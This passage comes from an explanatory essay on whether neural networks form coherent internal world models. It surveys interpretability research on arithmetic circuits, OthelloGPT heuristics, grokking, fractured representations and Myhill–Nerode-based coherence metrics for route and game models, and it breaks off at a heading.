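They then traced the steps in GPT-J. Attention heads bring the codes for the two numbers to the last position, MLP blocks 14 to 18 build the code for the sum, and blocks 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. The researchers suspect that blocks 14 to 18 use an identity such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they could not isolate the computation.

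The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the input to each important neuron as a sum of waves in $a$, $b$ and $a + b$ with the same four periods. When these descriptions replaced the real inputs, the neurons kept about 75% of their performance. A wave of period 5 peaks at every fifth number, so a neuron that responds to its peaks looks like a rule that checks the remainder after division by 5. A slow wave plus a slope can look like a rule that checks whether a number falls in a certain range. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* similarly reports that low-frequency features give the answer's rough size and high-frequency features determine properties such as whether it is even. Many of the heuristics may therefore be a shared code for numbers, viewed one neuron at a time. The ablation results would be similar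 in that case, because removing the neurons that read the code ruins the answer even if the code is intact.

Nikankin and colleagues consider the work on Fourier features a partial view of a more complex mechanism. They may be right that the model has no single procedure for arithmetic. In Llama3-8B, only 54% of the neurons important to either of two operations are important to both. The shared code also has limits. GPT-J's representation of numbers jumps at 100, which suggests a separate code for three-digit numbers. For multiplication by 1.5, the clock formula does worse than a generic summary of the activations (5.16 against 6.65).

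Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that a model may use the clocks alongside other methods. Zhong, Liu and colleagues found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that small changes to the training setup led smaller networks to learn different algorithms for the same modular addition task, and sometimes to use several in parallel.

### Othello as a collection of rules

Interventions by Li, Nanda and their colleagues showed that the Othello network represents the board internally and uses that representation. They didn't show how it works out the board from the moves, or the legal moves from the board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* gives evidence that the network does both with many independent rules, each confined to a small part of the board.

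The case study *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* describes a rule that applies when the last move was A4 and the squares B4 and C4 are occupied. The early layers then shift the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is only a good guess, because the rule also applies when B4 or C4 belongs to the current player, and the network then takes more layers to reach the correct board. The study reports that the rule operates across all games, but only hypothesizes that rules of this kind produce the whole board.

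There are 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal. Neurons in layers 4 to 6 cover 75% of them, each responding almost exactly when one of a few patterns for the same square appears. Switching off one of these neurons lowers the probability of the matching move by only 1.5% on average, so the network doesn't rely much on any single one.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) automated the search. For each neuron, the researchers fitted a decision tree that predicts the neuron's activation after at most four yes-or-no questions about the board. In layer 5, the trees fitted 913 of 2,048 neurons well (R² above 0.7). The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced well-fitted neurons with their trees, but did much worse when they deleted those neurons.

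A finer test gave a less clear result. For each square, Singh and colleagues switched off the neurons for one pattern that makes a move there legal. The move's probability fell by 0.057 on average in positions with that pattern, but also by 0.031 in positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. They conclude that the neurons do what the trees describe, and that the network also has mechanisms the trees miss.

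*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, the write-up of a bachelor's thesis, tested a set of rules for flipping discs. For each move, the author kept only the neurons whose rules applied and ablated the others. The network's record of flipped discs was no better than when every neuron was ablated, except in the later layers, where many neurons remained. The author calls this mild evidence against the rule-based account and allows that the code may have contained a bug.

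The thesis also describes a more uniform mechanism, in which many attention heads copy each square's colour from earlier moves, with more weight on recent moves and on moves that flipped the disc. A simple model of this copying matched 82% of what the attention layers recorded about occupied squares. So the same method serves most of the board, although different heads handle different regions. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* would be consistent with this, since it describes independent rules as a best guess and doesn't rule out a compact algorithm that runs alongside them.

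### Fractured and entangled

Kumar and colleagues turn the idea of many local mechanisms into a general hypothesis about training. They expect that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce a "fractured entangled representation". They argue against what they call representational optimism, the belief that good internal organisation arises by itself as models grow.

A representation is fractured if the network stores information about one concept in disconnected pieces and uses different pieces in different contexts. It is entangled if behaviours that should be independent affect one another, as when the neurons that set the hair colour in an image generator also change the foliage in the background. The route model of the town with six intersections is fractured but not entangled, since it has separate copies of the same street and changing one doesn't affect the others. The opposite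 ideal is a unified factored representation, which has one mechanism for each capability and keeps different capabilities separate.

The two skull networks are their main example. The evolved one came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. The site showed fifteen pictures at a time, the visitor chose one or more as parents, and the software mutated the small networks that generated them to make the next generation. This search had no target picture. The skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like skulls, so the later networks inherited symmetry instead of having to learn it. The other network had the same layout but started from random weights and learned by gradient descent, the standard method, which repeatedly changes all the weights slightly to reduce the error.

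Kumar and colleagues varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight controls how far the mouth opens and another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, no weight had such a recognisable effect. This is the expected result if the trained network is both fractured and entangled, because no single weight would control the mouth and each would affect several unrelated parts.

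For language models, the paper relies mostly on odd patterns of failure. GPT-3 (2020) correctly counted 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers as nine things in all three trials, but miscounted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as ten animals each time. In 2025, GPT-4o replaced chosen numbers in a list correctly but failed to replace chosen words in a sentence.

These examples are weak evidence about internal structure. Each involves only three trials of a model that is now old. In the word task, unlike the number task, a replacement also has to fit the grammar of the sentence, so a model that uses one procedure for replacing items could still fail. Kumar and colleagues instead take the influence of grammar as a sign of entanglement. GPT-4 no longer made the counting mistake, but they reply that more training data may hide a fracture without repairing it, as in the trained skull, which looks perfect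 on the outside. That is possible, but it means that only internal tests or later learning, and not correct answers, can count against the hypothesis.

### How far the skulls generalise

A network that draws one skull is very different from a language model. The picture networks use functions such as the bell curve, which is symmetrical and so makes symmetry easy to build in. Visitors to Picbreeder also chose its pictures over many generations, and people like symmetry. The trained network learned from a single skull, so nothing in its data indicated that skulls in general are symmetrical, whereas a language model's data includes addition in a vast number of contexts.

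Kumar and colleagues answer part of this. They argue that each pixel is a separate input, so the whole picture is comparable to all the answers a language model could give, not to a single example. They also trained networks with a simpler, more common activation function and found the same disorder. To test whether order might be spread across combinations of neurons, they moved all the weights together in random directions. The evolved skull still changed in coherent ways, but the trained one did not.

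Kumar and colleagues leave the effect of more data to future work. Training on many skulls might make a network discover their common symmetry, or it might lower the error while producing more fracture. Evolution alone doesn't seem to explain the difference either. In an earlier study, networks evolved by a similar method to match a fixed picture had many more neurons and connections than the Picbreeder originals. Kumar and colleagues therefore suspect the fixed target more than gradient descent. Language models also have a fixed target. Researchers have since begun to look for ways to train networks to form unified representations.

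### Can a bag of rules be coherent?

A comment under *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* raises a more basic difficulty, which is that a simple program can be hard to recognize when it runs in parallel. An ordinary program can check for legal Othello moves with a few nested loops, which the processor runs as a long series of small local checks. If a parallel machine such as a transformer did all of them at once, an observer would see many unrelated checks and no loop. Another comment points out that a transformer can't feed its finished board from one move into the calculation for the next, as a step-by-step procedure would. A game can have 60 moves, and the network has only eight layers.

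This objection seems right for legal moves. The rule that a move must trap opposing discs generates all 1,036 patterns, and a network with one accurate detector for each would treat every position correctly. More generally, a long enough list of simple rules can express any function on a finite set of inputs. Finding rules in a network therefore doesn't show that it treats equivalent cases differently. To show that, a researcher would have to find such cases, such as a pattern the network detects in one corner of the board but misses in the opposite corner.

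Nikankin and colleagues accept that heuristics can suffice for a board game, which has a limited number of patterns. They doubt that any such heuristic would extend to all possible results in arithmetic, because numbers have no upper limit. Llama3-8B also gets about 3% of additions wrong when the numbers go up to 300, while the school procedure would get none wrong. But a correct procedure running on noisy activations would also make mistakes, as people who know the school procedure do, so the errors aren't decisive. Nikankin and colleagues add that models that read each digit separately, as the school procedure requires, might work differently.

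The objection also applies to the third mark of coherence, that the same mechanism handles cases of the same kind. A thousand detectors built to the same plan meet this criterion only if "mechanism" means the plan rather than a particular set of neurons. If it means a set of neurons, almost any fast parallel network looks incoherent.

These findings depend partly on human judgment. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that their rule types are the ones people can recognise, and about 9% of the important neurons fit none of them. Simple rules are also easier to find than a computation spread over thousands of neurons, so researchers who look at single neurons will tend to find simple rules. In the skull experiment, the researchers judged by eye whether a change was meaningful. What looks entangled may also be efficient packing, because a network with more features to store than neurons must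 use the same neurons for several features.

Kumar and colleagues reply that they care about internal order because it affects what a network can do next. Separate rules can cover every case where data are plentiful, but where data are sparse, as at the edge of current knowledge, a model has to extend a principle it learned elsewhere, and it can't do that if it has only local versions of the principle. They expect the same problem when a network learns something new, as in their example of arithmetic in calculus and physics. These predictions don't depend on which network looks tidier, but the skull experiment doesn't test either one directly, because it varied the weights of finished networks and gave them nothing new to learn.

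## The case that coherence depends on the domain and the training

The Othello network seems to use an internal representation of the board, while Llama3-8B seems to add with thousands of small rules. Both findings can be right, since the two networks learned different things from different data. On the third view, the same mixture should appear inside a single model. A language model might have one consistent understanding of chess and only scattered rules about tax law, and within either subject it might combine a general mechanism with memorised cases. The mixture would depend on the data and the training.

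*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* cites an experiment that makes it plausible that coherence depends on the domain and the training. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that large neural networks could fit random labels perfectly, which is possible only by memorising them. When trained on real labels, the same kind of network also did well on new examples. So a network's design alone doesn't determine whether it learns a general pattern or memorises individual examples.

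### Understanding in degrees

In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, the philosopher David Freeborn says that a system understands a property of a domain if its predictions come reliably from an internal model that tracks real regularities. A regularity is real if a description of it takes less space than a list of the data and predicts the data better than chance. On this account, understanding comes in degrees. A model has a lot of it if it captures a domain's structure compactly and predicts well under many conditions. The route model of the town with six intersections has none, because it has compressed nothing.

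Freeborn describes the understanding of most trained networks as real but "only weakly unifying", because it often consists of fragments that each work locally instead of a few principles that work everywhere. He deliberately leaves out language models, because one would first have to ask whether they understand language, and then whether this gives them any understanding of the world that language describes. These two questions need different evidence.

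Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, do apply a graded account to language models. They take understanding to be a grasp of connections and distinguish three tiers:

- Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of the same thing. Anthropic researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they forced it to ten times its usual maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge.
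- State-of-the-world understanding connects things into facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist. It can also follow changes, as the Othello network's board does.
- Principled understanding connects facts through a rule, so that the model can handle new cases without relying on memorised ones.

The tiers apply to mechanisms, so one model can have mechanisms at every tier and others that involve no understanding. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" of many mechanisms that differ greatly in quality and run in parallel, apparently without central control. When Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway responds to "plays" and "sport" and makes sports in general more likely, while another responds to the name and makes basketball more likely.

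Those two pathways support the same answer, but parallel mechanisms can also conflict. Researchers have found a circuit in language models that checks the logical form of an argument, and other mechanisms, which respond to how plausible the content is, can override it. A model that has the general rule therefore still treats equivalent cases differently. It is less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being "vegetations" than one of the same form about apples being fruit.

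Beckmann and Queloz also describe a method that Merullo and colleagues developed to look for this mixture across a whole model. It measures how much the error, averaged over many inputs, rises when a weight is changed slightly. Changing a weight that serves many inputs raises the average noticeably, while changing one that serves a single memorised passage raises the error only on that passage and barely affects the average. When Merullo and colleagues removed the components with little effect on the average, the model largely lost its ability to recite text and answer factual questions from memory, but it mostly kept its logical reasoning and its ability to answer questions about text it was given.

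This is good evidence that some parts of a model are more widely useful than others. It is weaker evidence about rules and memorised cases, because a general rule for a rare subject would also have little effect on the average.

### From memorised sums to rotations

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes the clearest known case of a network moving from memorised answers to a rule. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, where the count starts again from zero at 113, so 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. The training data contained a random 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. This kind of delayed generalisation is known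 as grokking.

The finished network represents each number as an angle. For a number $a$, it computes $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ and the whole number $k$ says how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around the circle. It then combines the two numbers using the identities for adding angles:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

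A twelve-hour clock makes this easy to check by hand. Each hour is 30°, so 9 becomes 270°, with cosine 0 and sine −1, and 5 becomes 150°, with cosine −0.87 and sine 0.5. The first identity gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. Those are the cosine and sine of 60°, or two o'clock, which is five hours after nine. The calculation needs no separate step to subtract twelve because sine and cosine repeat every 360°.

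The network scores every candidate answer $c$ by $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is correct. For 55 + 71, a single slow circle with $k = 1$ would barely separate the correct answer, 13, which scores 1, from 14, which scores 0.998. The network instead adds the scores from five faster circles, with $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, 13 scores 5 and 14 scores −1.97, while the highest-scoring wrong answers, 29 and 110, score only 2.59.

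Nanda and colleagues checked this account by ablation. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it. Beckmann and Queloz treat the five circles as a small example of parallel mechanisms. But each circle contributes to every sum, while each of Llama3-8B's arithmetic rules applies to only some sums. So the network that Nanda and colleagues studied has the third mark of coherence, because it uses the same mechanism for cases of the same kind.

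The same ablations let the researchers follow the rule and the memorised answers separately during training. In the first phase, the network memorised the training sums. In the second, the rotation circuit formed gradually while the memorised answers were still there. In the third, weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers. Accuracy on unseen sums jumped only in this third phase. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to the memorised answers, which added noise to the circuit's answers to new sums until weight decay removed them.

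For a long stretch of training, then, the same network contained both a general rule and a list of memorised cases, but its poor test scores barely reflected the rule. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise divides the network's circuits into a generalising family and a memorising family, and hypothesises that only these two matter for its error on this task.

### How far modular addition carries

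The conditions of this experiment favour learning a rule. The network learns one task without exceptions and sees the same few thousand sums repeatedly, and its training penalises large weights. A large language model learns many tasks at once, often with many exceptions, and sees much of its text only once or a few times. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that large models also represent numbers on circles, but that doesn't show that the models went through the same three phases. Nikankin and colleagues did not see a rule take over in this way in Pythia-6.9B.

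Even for modular addition, the result depends on the network's architecture. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that one-layer networks without attention used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers (56 for 113), while one-layer transformers used far fewer.

Researchers can also mistake an orderly method for a disordered one. Those who looked for circles in networks trained on modular multiplication found a mixture of all frequencies and concluded that the method must be less orderly. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), they were using the wrong coordinates. The network turns multiplication into addition by using exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 4 is 3⁴ and 5 is 3⁵, so we can multiply them by adding the exponents, which gives 3⁹. The powers of 3 repeat every six steps, so 3⁹ equals 3³, which is 6. Direct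 multiplication gives the same answer, because 4 × 5 = 20, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7. If we order the numbers by exponent, the network's circles become visible again. A finding that a model is fragmentary in some domain may therefore reflect the researcher's choice of coordinates.

### Training for unity

If training affects how unified a network is, it should be possible to train for unity directly. Two recent papers try this. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who also worked on the skull experiment, are co-authors of both. The goal is a unified factored representation, the opposite of a fractured entangled one.

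Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, train a second network alongside the main one and call it a unified factored organizer. It squeezes the main network's activations through a narrow layer, just two numbers wide in the arithmetic experiments, and tries to rebuild them. The main network then has two errors to reduce:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{rebuild}}$$

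Here $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second error. The idea is that activations with a common pattern are easier to rebuild than a collection of special cases. The researchers rescale the activations first, so that the main network can't reduce the second error by shrinking them all. They also train the organizer only on the activations it already rebuilds best. Otherwise it would adapt to the irregular ones, and the pressure on the main network to make them regular would fade.

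The activations form a table laid out like an attribution matrix, with a row for each example and a column for each component. One version of the organizer compresses the columns, and the other compresses the rows. Both versions work on either neurons or attention weights.

The main test was division modulo 97. The researchers trained a two-layer transformer on half of the 9,312 problems and counted the steps until it solved 99% of the other half. The table shows the column version applied to attention weights, which gave the largest gains. Each row covers eight runs.

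| Training | Median steps to 99% | Runs that got there |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay only | 98,000 | 8 |
| Weight decay and organizer | 8,000 | 8 |
| Weight decay and organizer trained on all activations | 38,000 | 8 |
| Weight decay and untrained organizer | – | 1 |
| Neither | 1,255,000 | 8 |
| Organizer only | 11,000 | 6 |

The speed-up in steps is large, but the step count leaves out the organizer's extra computation. Some of the speed-up may come from the narrow layer alone. In the row version for attention, an organizer with fixed random weights cut the median from 98,000 steps to 33,000, while a trained one cut it to 13,000.

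It is less clear whether the organizer makes networks more unified. A network can learn a rule sooner without organising it better, and the ordinary network also reached 99%, by which time its activations were regular too. How well the organizer can rebuild the activations is a more direct measure, but it is flawed because duplicates are easy to compress. Sheppard and colleagues also trained networks to draw a butterfly from Picbreeder. The column version produced more symmetrical neurons than ordinary training, but many of them were redundant. A network that stores the same regularity in many neurons counts as fractured under the definition in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, however regular each neuron looks. The results also varied with the random starting weights.

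In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley test what networks forget, using tasks that include the function $y = |x|$, which is symmetrical about zero. They built a unified network by hand that computes $\max(0,x) + \max(0,-x)$, and trained ordinary networks on the same function. They then trained each network further, only on values of $x$ from zero up, moving the slope in small steps from 1 to 0.25 and back. After twenty rounds, they measured how well each network still did on negative values. The unified network forgot much less than the ordinary ones, but it had no such advantage when they retrained it on a saw-tooth wave, which doesn't fit its structure.

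To see whether training could produce the same benefit, they penalized any neuron that responded differently to $x$ and $-x$, which reduced forgetting. In the butterfly network, a similar penalty that encouraged left–right symmetry reduced forgetting by 47%, while one that encouraged the wrong symmetry, top to bottom, increased it. The increase makes it unlikely that just any extra penalty would have helped.

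Another method was to train a new network to copy which inputs a unified network treats as similar. This helped significantly in three of four picture tasks. Both methods need either a known symmetry or a unified network to copy, and nobody has either for most of what a language model learns. The organizer needs neither, but Sheppard and colleagues have tested it only on small networks with fixed-length inputs.

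### What the view has to rule out

The view that coherence depends on the domain and the training is testable only if its proponents predict how specific properties of the data or training affect coherence, and researchers can measure those properties before they test for it. Otherwise, the view is compatible with any result. Proponents could infer from a model's coherence about chess that its chess data was favourable, and from its incoherence about tax law that its tax data was not. The three tiers don't solve this problem, because researchers can classify a mechanism only after they have found it.

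Coherence may depend on how many routes to the same state appear in the training data. In addition modulo 113, 113 different pairs give each answer, and about 34 of them are in the training data. One mechanism that computes the sum handles all 34, while memorising them takes 34 entries. The town's drivers, by contrast, always go from A to E by way of B, so no trip in their data shows that "south, east" from A ends in the same place as "east, south". If so, a model trained on random walks through a town should treat equivalent cases more alike than one trained on shortest routes. Researchers have since made this comparison.

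How thoroughly the training data covers a topic may also affect coherence. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks grok faster when they train on a larger share of the possible cases. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that language models may likewise have more unified representations of well-covered topics than of sparsely covered ones. A fair test would have to compare topics on which the model is equally accurate, because more data also means fewer mistakes. A model that makes almost no mistakes will look consistent whatever its mechanism.

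These two predictions can conflict. A software licence that appears a million times in the training data has excellent coverage but only one route through the text. Memorisation seems more likely in that case, but proponents of the view have to say beforehand whether coverage or the number of routes matters more.

Weight decay may affect how soon a model comes to rely on a rule without deciding whether it does. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking without regularisation (a penalty such as weight decay) in runs of 40,000 steps. The transformers in the table above did grok without it, but took about thirteen times as long as with it. This is only a loose comparison, because the tasks differed. Longer training may not always bring more unity either, since researchers have reported that the reuse of circuits across examples can fall during pretraining.

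A researcher could rank a model's domains by these properties and publish the ranking before testing for coherence. If domains with many routes and good coverage were no more coherent than the others at equal accuracy, this version of the view would be wrong. Counting routes requires access to the training data, which most developers of large models don't release, so for now the test is practical mainly with models whose training data is public and models that researchers train themselves.

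## Does the model treat equivalent situations alike?

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained some models on shortest routes through Manhattan and others on random walks. They tested whether each model treats two trips alike once both have reached the same place. Their test covers the first two marks of coherence, that a model treats equivalent cases alike and keeps different cases apart. It uses only the probabilities of the next tokens, so it doesn't require finding a map in the activations.

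### A town as an automaton

The test needs a domain that a deterministic finite automaton can describe. Such an automaton has a finite list of states, a list of tokens, and a table that gives the next state for every state and token. In the town of six intersections, if we ignore destinations, the states are the intersections and the tokens are the compass directions. From E, "north" leads to B. There is no street south of E, so "south" leads to a reject state, from which no move is valid. A sequence is valid if it never reaches the reject state.

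In the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s, two sequences are equivalent and count as the same state if exactly the same continuations are valid after both. A finite automaton can describe a domain if and only if this rule produces a finite number of groups of equivalent sequences, and the smallest such automaton has one state per group. For any two of its states, some continuation is therefore valid from one but not the other, though the shortest such continuation may be many moves long.

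A model has recovered the automaton if, after every valid sequence, it accepts exactly the valid continuations. Vafa and colleagues prove that this is the same as correctly judging, after every valid sequence, whether each possible next token is valid. But a model that is nearly always right about the next token may still be far from recovering the automaton.

They show why with a game they call cumulative Connect-4. Two players drop discs into a grid with seven columns until the grid is full, and four in a row doesn't end the game. A move is valid if its column still has room, so the state is the number of discs in each column. Now take a model that ignores the game and gives each column a probability of 1/7. If the grid has 1,000 rows, each column can hold from 0 to 1,000 discs, and the share of states without a full column is

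$$\left(\tfrac{1000}{1001}\right)^7 \approx 0.993$$

In 99.3% of states, then, every move this model could make is valid, although it has no information about the board.

Longer continuations help only if they are valid on one board but not the other. In one pair of boards that Vafa and colleagues use as an example, the shortest such continuation has four moves, but other continuations as long as 29 moves are valid on both. A tester who tried only those would not notice that the boards differ.

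### The boundary between two states

The test therefore uses continuations that are valid from one state but not the other. A car can go north, west or east from E, and west or south from C. With up to two moves, the shortest continuations that are valid from E but not from C are "north", "east" and "west, north". The last one counts because going west takes a car from E to D and from C to B, and it can then go north only from D.

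The full set of such continuations, of any length, is the Myhill–Nerode boundary between the two states, written here as $B^W(q_1,q_2)$. A model also has a boundary, $B^m(s_1,s_2)$, for any sequence $s_1$ that leads to $q_1$ and any sequence $s_2$ that leads to $q_2$. To find it, the researchers treat a continuation as accepted if the model gives each of its tokens a probability above a threshold $\epsilon$. They then compare the two boundaries:

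$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B^W(q_1,q_2) \cap (L^m(s_1) \setminus L^m(s_2))|}{|B^W(q_1,q_2)|}$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|B^m(s_1,s_2) \cap (L^W(q_1) \setminus L^W(q_2))|}{|B^m(s_1,s_2)|}$$

Here $L^W(q)$ contains the continuations that are valid from state $q$, $L^m(s)$ contains those the model accepts after sequence $s$, and the backslash means "but not in". Recall is the share of real differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real.

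If a model's only mistake about the two cars is accepting "east" for the car at C, it misses one of the three real differences, so its recall is 2/3. If its only mistake is instead rejecting "west" for the car at C, its boundary is "north", "east" and "west". Its precision is then 2/3, because both cars can actually go west.

For the distinction metrics, the researchers sample pairs of different states and average precision and recall over them. For the compression metric, they sample two different sequences that lead to the same state. There is no real difference between the sequences' possible continuations, so recall is undefined and any difference in the model's output is an error. The pair scores 1 if the model's boundary is empty and 0 otherwise. The Connect-4 model that gives every column the same probability passes every compression test because its output never changes, but its recall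 is zero for every pair of different boards.

A long trip has too many possible continuations to check them all. For each compression test, Vafa and colleagues drew 30 complete continuations from the model after one sequence in a pair and checked whether the model also accepted them after the other. A single rejected token fails the pair, so more samples could lower the score but not raise it.

### Taxi rides through Manhattan

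The city in the main experiment has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example consists of an origin, a destination, a list of compass directions and an end token. A state is the pair of current intersection and destination, so there are almost 21 million states. Any move along a street is valid, even if it leads away from the destination.

The researchers built three training sets. The first contains the shortest routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides in early 2014 (2.9 million routes, 120 million tokens). The second also uses taxi pickup and drop-off points from that period, but contains the shortest routes in 50 versions of the city, each with random delays added to the streets to imitate traffic (31 million routes, 1.7 billion tokens). The third contains random walks (91 million walks, 4.7 billion tokens). The model trained on the first set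 has 89 million weights, and the other two models have 1.5 billion each.

All three models gave valid routes for 96% to 99% of trips whose origin and destination had not appeared together in training. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time. The table compares two older tests (the first two columns of figures) with the new metrics at a threshold of 0.01.

| Training routes | Top next move is legal | Probe finds location | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
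|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

When two trips had reached the same intersection on the way to the same destination, the shortest-route model accepted different continuations in 90% of cases, even though all three models seem to have learned the city's layout by the older tests. A linear probe could still read the car's location from the model's activations 91% of the time, so a model can encode the state without treating equal states alike.

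The random-walk model almost never confused two different states, but it failed half of the compression tests. It passed all of them when the researchers compared only the next move, because its predictions for equivalent trips differed only in later moves.

The results fit the prediction that a model learns to treat equivalent cases alike when its data contain many routes to the same state. They don't isolate that cause, because the random-walk model also had 39 times as many training tokens as the shortest-route model and about 17 times as many weights. But the model trained with traffic was as large as the random-walk model and had 14 times as many tokens as the shortest-route model, and its compression score was no better than that model's. The kind of route therefore seems to matter more than the amount of data or the size of the model.

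### Drawing the city from the routes

Vafa and colleagues also collected 6,400 routes from each model, between random pairs of intersections, and tried to draw a street map on which all of that model's routes would be possible. Their procedure keeps the real intersections and uses real streets wherever a route follows them. When a route makes an illegal move, the procedure invents a street for it and chooses the far end so that the rest of the route fits for as long as possible. In the main version, each intersection can have at most four outgoing streets, all in different directions, and no street can span more than half a mile.

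The map from the random-walk model includes streets labelled north-west that run east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others. About 20% of the model's routes between random start and end points were illegal, so a model with a correct internal map that made occasional mistakes might have produced the same errors. To check, the researchers took legal routes and mislabelled one move in 20% of them. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one.

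The control rules out isolated labelling mistakes, but a model's own errors can disrupt a route more. After a wrong label, the rest of the altered route still follows real streets, so adding one false street to the map accounts for it. A model that makes a mistake has to generate the rest of the route from there, and it may go wrong again because it has lost track of its position, even if its internal map is correct. The drawn map also omits 1,987 of the 6,400 routes, because the procedure could not fit them onto any map it was allowed to draw.

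### Detours

Closing a street in the town of six intersections showed the difference between a map and a list of routes. Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test by forcing the models off their chosen routes. At each move, they had a fixed probability of replacing the model's choice with a random legal turn that still left a valid route to the destination. The table gives the share of routes that were valid to the end.

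| Training routes | No detours | 1% of moves | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

An average route in the shortest-route data has about 38 moves. With a 1% chance of a detour at each move, roughly two thirds of such routes would have no detour (0.99³⁸ is 0.68), so a score of 0.69 suggests that the model rarely recovered from one. The results were similar when the researchers chose the legal turn that the model considered least likely, except that the random-walk model's score fell to 0.51 at the highest detour rate.

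The models rank broadly the same on the detour test as on the new metrics, and Vafa and colleagues take this as support for the metrics. But the test isn't equally hard for all three models. Unexpected turns are normal in random walks, whereas a model trained on shortest routes has never seen a pointless turn. Some of that model's failures may come from this unfamiliarity and would have occurred even with a good map.

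### Champions and random players

Othello allows a cleaner comparison because Li and colleagues had already trained two otherwise similar networks, one on championship games and the other on random legal moves. Vafa and colleagues looked for boards that at least two of 1,000 random games had reached, and compared each network's predictions after the different openings that led to the same board.

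The network trained on championship games scored 0.00 for compression, 0.65 for distinction precision and 0.27 for distinction recall. The network trained on random games scored 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00 on the same measures. When the researchers replaced 10% of the moves with random legal ones, 5% of the championship network's games remained legal to the end, compared with 97% for the other network. Vafa suggests in MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* that this is because random players show the full set of possible moves, including bad ones that champions wouldn't make.

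The championship network was also trained on far fewer games, so the comparison has the same weakness as the one between taxi models. The test covers mainly boards from early in the game, because random games soon diverge and rarely reach the same board after that.

Researchers have described networks trained on random Othello games, the kind that scored 0.98 on the compression test, as bags of heuristics. If that description is right, a large collection of local rules can treat equivalent boards almost perfectly alike, at least in the opening. The test is then evidence about what a network's mechanisms achieve together, but not about how many there are.

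### Three people in three seats

Vafa and colleagues tested general language models with puzzles about three people in three seats. The state is the set of seating arrangements still possible after the statements so far. For example, "A is in seat 2" and "B is two seats away from C" both leave exactly two arrangements, BAC and CAB. A coherent model should therefore classify any further statement the same way after either one, with "B is in seat 1" as possible and "C is in seat 2" as impossible.

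The researchers let the models reason step by step and asked them whether a new statement was compatible with the earlier ones. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements allowed only one arrangement, but it scored 0.21 for compression and 0.56 for distinction recall. The other seven models' compression scores ranged from 0.08 for Llama 2 (70B) to 0.53 for Qwen 1.5 (110B). The paper's text gives the maximum compression score as below 40%. This contradicts its table, which is the better guide because it lists each model's score.

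These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are no guide to current models. The scores are also hard to interpret, because each compression test used five further statements and a single disagreement meant failure. Suppose a model judges every statement correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. Its two verdicts on a statement then agree 82% of the time, and all five pairs agree only 37% of the time (0.82⁵). Under the same assumptions, an accuracy of about 84% per verdict would produce GPT-4's score of 0.21. A low score may therefore reflect ordinary reasoning mistakes rather than two conflicting pictures of the seats.

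### Chess boards and adversarial games

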